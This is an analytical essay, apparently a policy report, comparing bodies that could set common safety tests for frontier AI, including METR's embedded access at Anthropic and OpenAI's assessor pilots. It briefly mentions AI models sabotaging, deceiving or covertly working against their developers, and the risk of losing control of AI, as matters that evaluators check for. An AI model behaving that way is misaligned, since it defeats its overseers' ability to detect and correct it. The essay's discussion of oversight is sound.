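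Publishing results without interpreting them is harder to justify for safety tests than for climate models. Even CMIP left many users without guidance when it did this with the hot models. If an AI body found that a model could help an amateur build a weapon, it would be irresponsible to publish only a table of scores. The body should explain what it found and how confident it is, and leave the decision about release to the company or to a government with the legal power to intervene. It would be doing more than CMIP does, but it would not be certifying models.

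Even so, the separation may not last. If a law or a company's safety policy made release depend on a particular score, the panel's choice of setup would in practice decide whether a model was released. The panel could not prevent this, but it could publish its methods before anyone attached consequences to them and refuse to change a test while a developer's release depended on the result.

### The competition-law problem

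US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that harm competition, even if their purpose is good. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

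The alleged agreement was made mostly in public. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing development. The leaders of the other three companies responded favourably the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked for government support.

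These are only allegations, and the case concerns the pace of development, not testing. The case still shows why a panel that includes developers would face legal risk. If competitors agreed that no model could go on sale until it passed their test, a customer could call the test a joint restriction on supply. Panel meetings might also reveal launch dates or unreleased abilities to rivals.

A smaller company could complain that the incumbents had chosen tests or entry rules to keep it out. ARC Prize, for instance, generally requires commercial providers on its verified leaderboard to earn more than $10 million a month. The rule has a scientific purpose, because companies with many customers are less likely to build a model just for the benchmark. But if three large developers had voted for the same rule, smaller companies could suspect that it was meant to exclude them.

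The plaintiffs' position suggests a safer design. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they object to a deal that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to each company deciding for itself to slow down. An independent body could sign a separate contract with each developer, test its model and publish the result. Each developer would then make its own decision about release, without promising its rivals what it would do.

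Developers could still give technical advice in writing, which would be published with confidential information removed. They should not see one another's unreleased results. This arrangement probably reduces the legal risk considerably, though lawyers would have to check the details. Its main drawback is that the panel loses some of the informal discussion that helps CMIP's centres spot an impractical request early.

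In his essay, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, but Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. According to Fortune, the plaintiffs do not oppose a request for an exemption or for regulation. But President Trump has rejected calls for regulation, so a new body would be unwise to depend on getting either.

### Objections to putting scientists in charge

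In the September proposals, Amodei wanted the government to mediate or at least permit talks between developers, and Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. As reported, neither proposal would have independent scientists choose the tests. ARC Prize's policy comes closer because three academics review its methods, scoring standards and data security, although they do not check every result and the foundation makes the decisions.

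Developers might ignore a panel with no legal power. ARC Prize's results table includes models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and several Chinese companies, which is some evidence that they would take part. But a high reasoning score is good advertising, and companies have much less to gain from a test that might reveal a dangerous ability, so voluntary participation is likely to work better for reasoning tests. Buyers, insurers or governments would probably have to ask for safety results before every developer agreed to provide them.

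A more serious objection is that such a body would be too slow. CMIP6 took about two years to agree on its core experiments, whereas ARC-AGI-3 went from launch to a perfect score in about eight months. A volunteer committee that debated every new task would always be late. The committee could instead approve the general method once a year and let paid staff write and replace the tasks, much as CMIP's panels delegate work to task teams. Its scientists would still have to step in when a change affected what a score meant.

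Outsiders may also know too little about the models. OpenAI noticed a memory problem that made its model look far weaker than it was in normal use, and it knew which settings would fix it. This is a strong reason to consult developers but a much weaker reason to give them votes. ARC Prize could test OpenAI's explanation by running the same model with and without those settings, and so could any independent panel with enough computing time.

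Scientists are not automatically neutral either. Many have worked for a developer, hope to work for one or receive its computing credits. A panel that excluded all of them might be too small to do the work. Declarations of interest, fixed terms and a rule that members step aside when their own interests are involved would help. CMIP's experience suggests that the declarations should be public from the start, because critics will otherwise look for the connections themselves and may exaggerate them.

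### Five questions for any candidate

1. Who appoints it? No developer should be able to choose or remove the people who judge its models. An open call helps, but someone outside the panel should make the final choice. ARC Prize names its three academic reviewers, but its policy does not explain who selected them.

2. Who pays? Developers can contribute through a common fund without choosing what the money supports. A body that depends on one company, or on one government's annual grant, could lose its independence without any change to its written rules. ARC Prize accepts money and computing credits from AI companies, discloses the donors and gives them no control over testing.

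3. Who sets the tests? The answer should cover the tasks, the setup, the effort level and the spending limit, because a change to any of them can alter the result. It should also identify who may see the hidden tasks.

4. Who can block publication? A good answer limits security deletions to specific material and sets a deadline that applies even if the developer never releases the model. Sponsors and developers should have no general veto.

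5. Who settles disputes? A developer, an outside researcher or a member of the public should be able to challenge a result and get a written answer by a fixed date. The people who decide should not be the ones who designed the test, and they should publish their reasons whether or not the score changes.

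## Which existing bodies could take that role

No existing body has a good answer to all five questions. The evaluators who know unreleased models best depend on developers for access, and the most independent scientific bodies don't test models.

There are eight plausible candidates. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and a network of government institutes already test frontier models. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, runs benchmarks, and the Frontier Model Forum is the large developers' association. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report assess other people's research. ISO and IEC, whose members are national bodies, write international technical standards. The International Science Council co-sponsors WCRP but has no similar programme for AI.

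| Body | Who appoints it? | Who pays? | Who sets the tests? | Who can block publication? | Who settles disputes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluators | Their own boards; OpenAI also approves Transluce's on-site staff | Mainly donors; developers supply computing | The evaluators, within a scope agreed with each developer | Developers can have passages removed; OpenAI can also request delays | In Transluce's case, OpenAI's executives or a board committee |
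| Network of government institutes | Each member government | Each member government | The members, by agreement | Each government, for its own institute's work | Apparently no public procedure |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Mostly the UN's existing budget | Nobody; it runs no tests | No government has a formal veto | The panel itself |
| International AI Safety Report | The UK government chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | The UK government | Nobody; it runs no tests | No government; the writers control the content | The chair and writers |
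| MLCommons | Its members and board | Mainly its members | Working groups that include companies | A company can withdraw its own hardware result | Review groups that include competitors |
| Frontier Model Forum | The developers | The developers | Nobody; it publishes guidance | Presumably the developers | Apparently no public procedure |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies | Membership fees and sales of standards | National delegations agree on methods but run no tests | National bodies can vote down a draft | A formal appeals process |
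| International Science Council | Academies and scientific unions elect its board | Membership fees and grants | Nobody yet | The rules of any new panel would decide | The rules of any new panel would decide |

### METR inside Anthropic

METR comes closest to doing the job already. In October 2025 and March 2026 it published reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff do.

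Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require narrow redactions in categories of sensitive information fixed in advance, but it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement with that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison overstates METR's power, because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers and METR does not. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to give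 up the audit.

The point about revocable access is hard to answer. The point about staff also has some force, since METR's autumn assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

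But METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic in public. In May METR (2026) found that the evidence in one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes, so readers could see what the criticism had achieved. METR and Anthropic disagreed again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July.

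The redactions are the bigger problem. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

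That may well be a good reason, since a published shortcut could speed up every competitor. But a company would also want to withhold it for purely commercial reasons, and no independent person appears to have had the final say on whether each deletion was necessary. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it, which other scientists could have helped with. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are not settled, so researchers cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgments they cannot inspect.

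### What OpenAI allows its assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. OpenAI had set out principles for outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of these principles is time to fix a problem before the findings are published. A short delay makes sense if a report would reveal a security hole, but it needs a fixed limit.

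Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can work with a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can read the models' raw reasoning and a selection of the company's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

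Transluce has editorial control of its report, but the agreement bars it from publishing any results about internal-only models. Transluce could therefore find that a model in daily use at OpenAI is dangerous and be unable to publish that finding. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disagreements about access or redactions to that committee. This is the closest that any of these agreements comes to an appeal process, although the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure.

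Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and expects to publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the agreement at length. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of the work as essential to the agreement.

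METR's assignment at OpenAI is narrower than its access at Anthropic. In the first phase, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run but cannot freely move on to other runs.

Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models, is the least convincing independent check. The main audience for its work will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. He thinks the assignment looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair.

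In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilot because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

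### Why the evaluators' results are hard to compare

Better access alone would not give the public comparable results. METR will know a great deal about Anthropic's research and a fair amount about one training run at OpenAI, but it cannot compare the two if it asked different questions about different models. OpenAI has described earlier outside testing as open-ended work in which each team applies its own methods. This is a good way to find unexpected problems, but it doesn't provide a common core of tests.

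METR and Transluce were among the founders of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators that started in late 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers the minimum conditions under which an independent evaluator should work. Transluce will use it to document the terms of the OpenAI pilot. The Forum could next agree on a few tests that every member would run in the same way, although members would have to give up some freedom to choose their methods.

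### The network of government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China was not among them. The UK coordinates the network but has no authority over the other members.

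In 2026 the members met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference. The UK's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI (2026), reports that the meeting coincided with the completion of their first joint guide to best practice. The guide (NAAIMES, 2026) advises third-party evaluators on the stages of their work, including how to choose a test and how to draw out a model's full abilities, but it does not assign them a common set of tests. The members have also tried joint testing exercises, so they could probably agree on a core set of tests if their governments wanted one.

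The British institute belongs to a government department, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Both governments removed "safety" from their institute's name in 2025, and the network did the same later that year. Renaming an institute need not change what it tests, but it shows how easily a minister can redirect it. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* noted that Chris Fall would reportedly be CAISI's new director.

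The network's advantage is that governments can protect secrets. An institute can hire people with security clearances, test models for knowledge of biological weapons and warn a minister the same day. A public log of the network's tests would be harder to get, because each government decides what its own institute releases.

### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN panel has the best rules on membership of any candidate. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February by 117 votes to two. The US was one of the two against. The members were chosen through an open call, serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. CMIP's infrastructure panel has no such limit, and two institutions once supplied half of its members.

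But the panel's job is to summarise existing research in an annual report for governments, without recommending particular policies. It has no laboratory and no mandate to commission tests, and it cannot cover military uses of AI. The General Assembly could widen the mandate, but that would mean reopening a negotiation that the US, home to most of the leading developers, has already opposed.

The International AI Safety Report has a lighter structure. The UK government commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, appointed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair and placed the secretariat in what is now the AI Security Institute. About 30 countries and several international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts, but the writers decide on the content. The report has had two full editions, in January 2025 and February 2026. It depends heavily on the UK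 government's funding and its chair's reputation.

Both bodies could ask developers for comparable results by a fixed date. Developers may ignore a request from an unknown committee, but they would find it awkward if a report that dozens of governments read showed their results as missing. Neither body should run the tests itself, because it would then be judging evidence from tests it had designed. The IPCC does not run climate models for the same reason.

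### MLCommons, the Frontier Model Forum and the standards bodies

MLCommons has the most practical experience of getting competitors to run the same test. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast hardware trains and runs AI models. MLPerf has a "closed" division, where everyone runs an equivalent model under the same rules, and an "open" one, where competitors can change much more. ARC Prize's two setups for testing frontier models serve a similar purpose. Companies that submit results to MLPerf can examine one another's entries and object before publication, so MLCommons also has a working procedure for disputes.

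The procedure works because competitors have a strong incentive to find problems in each other's results. It would suit safety tests less well, since a company can withdraw a poor hardware result before anyone outside sees it. MLCommons also has a safety benchmark, AILuminate, which mostly tests how chatbots respond to harmful requests. MLCommons's members include Google, Nvidia and other companies with a large stake in the results. A more independent panel could hire MLCommons to run the tests, but should not let its members choose what to test.

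The Frontier Model Forum is easier to rule out. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its member companies fund and control it, so it fails the criteria on appointment and funding, however good its tests are. It can still give an independent panel the technical advice it would need. The Forum has described how its members use outside assessors, and it concedes that the lack of technical standards makes the assessors' results hard to compare.

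ISO and IEC could help to fill that gap. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, gives each participating country one vote. A draft standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A national body that objects can use a formal appeals process, which CMIP and most of the AI bodies lack. However, the experts in national delegations often work for the companies concerned. A standard also typically takes about three years, by which time any list of test questions would be out of date.

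A standard could instead fix what changes slowly, such as which settings an evaluator must report. NIST is drafting a standard on AI testing for others to develop further, and wants it to fit with those that ISO and IEC have published or are preparing. A task group for the draft is one of the six focus areas of the NIST AI Consortium, whose work NIST expected to resume fully in August 2026. General rules may not suit the most capable models, though. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked for an appendix with separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. The Forum's member developers have an interest in what that appendix says, but they are right that methods for testing a spam filter are of little use for testing an agent that can write and run its own code.

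### The International Science Council as a sponsor

The International Science Council is a federation of more than 250 scientific organisations, including the US National Academy of Sciences and the China Association for Science and Technology. Its members elect its governing board. The Council could issue an open call for a panel on AI evaluation and appoint the panel's members itself, rather than letting developers choose them. Few other bodies could invite Chinese and American scientists onto such a panel without first getting the two governments to agree.

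The Council would bring legitimacy but very little else. It depends on membership fees and grants, and it has no evaluators on staff and no agreements with AI developers. Some of its members are also close to their governments, so the panel would need its own conflict-of-interest rule that covers positions with governments as well as companies.

Donors or governments would also have to pay for the tests, because running even a single benchmark on a frontier model can be expensive, as ARC Prize's costs show.

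### Political openings in late 2026

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His call gives supporters of common tests a date to work towards. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the idea, and the US vote against the scientific panel suggests that agreement will be difficult.

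On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A core set of tests that relied on the Paris Call alone would therefore leave out Google's Gemini, one of the strongest models available, and every model from China.

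In a separate US commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies including Anthropic pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its pilot as a way of keeping that pledge. Under the pledge, each company finds its own evaluators. Anthropic also plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators who work inside developers, including their funding, access and independence. The proposal could be useful, but a developer should not decide who pays its evaluators.

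### Three ways to set it up

These candidates suggest three forms for a new body: a committee of scientists under a neutral sponsor such as the International Science Council, a stronger version of the government network, or a federation of evaluators built on the AI Evaluator Forum. They would respond very differently to a hard case, such as a test finding that an unreleased model can help an amateur make a biological weapon when the developer insists that the test is flawed.

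A committee of scientists would be the fairest judge of that dispute. It could ask people who did not design the test to review it, and publish their reasons without the dangerous details. It could also hold American, European and Chinese developers to the same rules. Its main weakness is that developers would not have to give it access to their models, so it might have no result to judge.

The government institutes would be better at dealing with the danger itself. They can examine the evidence in secure conditions and tell people with the power to act, and a government can make testing compulsory if its parliament agrees. But each institute answers to its own government. If the developer is a national champion, ministers may prefer to keep the result secret, and other countries will suspect them of doing so even when they don't.

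Evaluators who already work inside the developer would probably find the problem first, since they know the models and could adapt a test within days. A federation would also be quick to create, because the association exists and its members already have contracts. Its weakness is that the companies being evaluated award those contracts, so an evaluator that publishes too many unwelcome findings may not get another. The members could agree to refuse any contract below a common standard, but a developer could then hire a firm outside the federation. Anthropic already uses Accenture alongside the nonprofits.

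The committee is the best of the three for choosing the core tests and settling disputes. It would lack access and staff, but evaluators and government institutes could supply both under contract. Independence would be harder to add to the other two, because a government network answers to governments and a federation needs the developers' permission. The evaluators could run most of the tests, and the institutes could run those that involve weapons or other secrets. Each developer would deal with the committee separately, which would reduce the competition-law risk.

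Such a committee could begin without waiting for the UN or for every developer to sign up, using models already on sale and Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. For a first round, it could choose three or four tests and ask two evaluators to run each under the same published conditions. This would show whether independent evaluators can get the same answer from the same test, which the committee would need to know before asking for access to anything more dangerous. It would reveal nothing about the models that companies keep for themselves, so it would not replace METR's work at Anthropic or the pilots at OpenAI.
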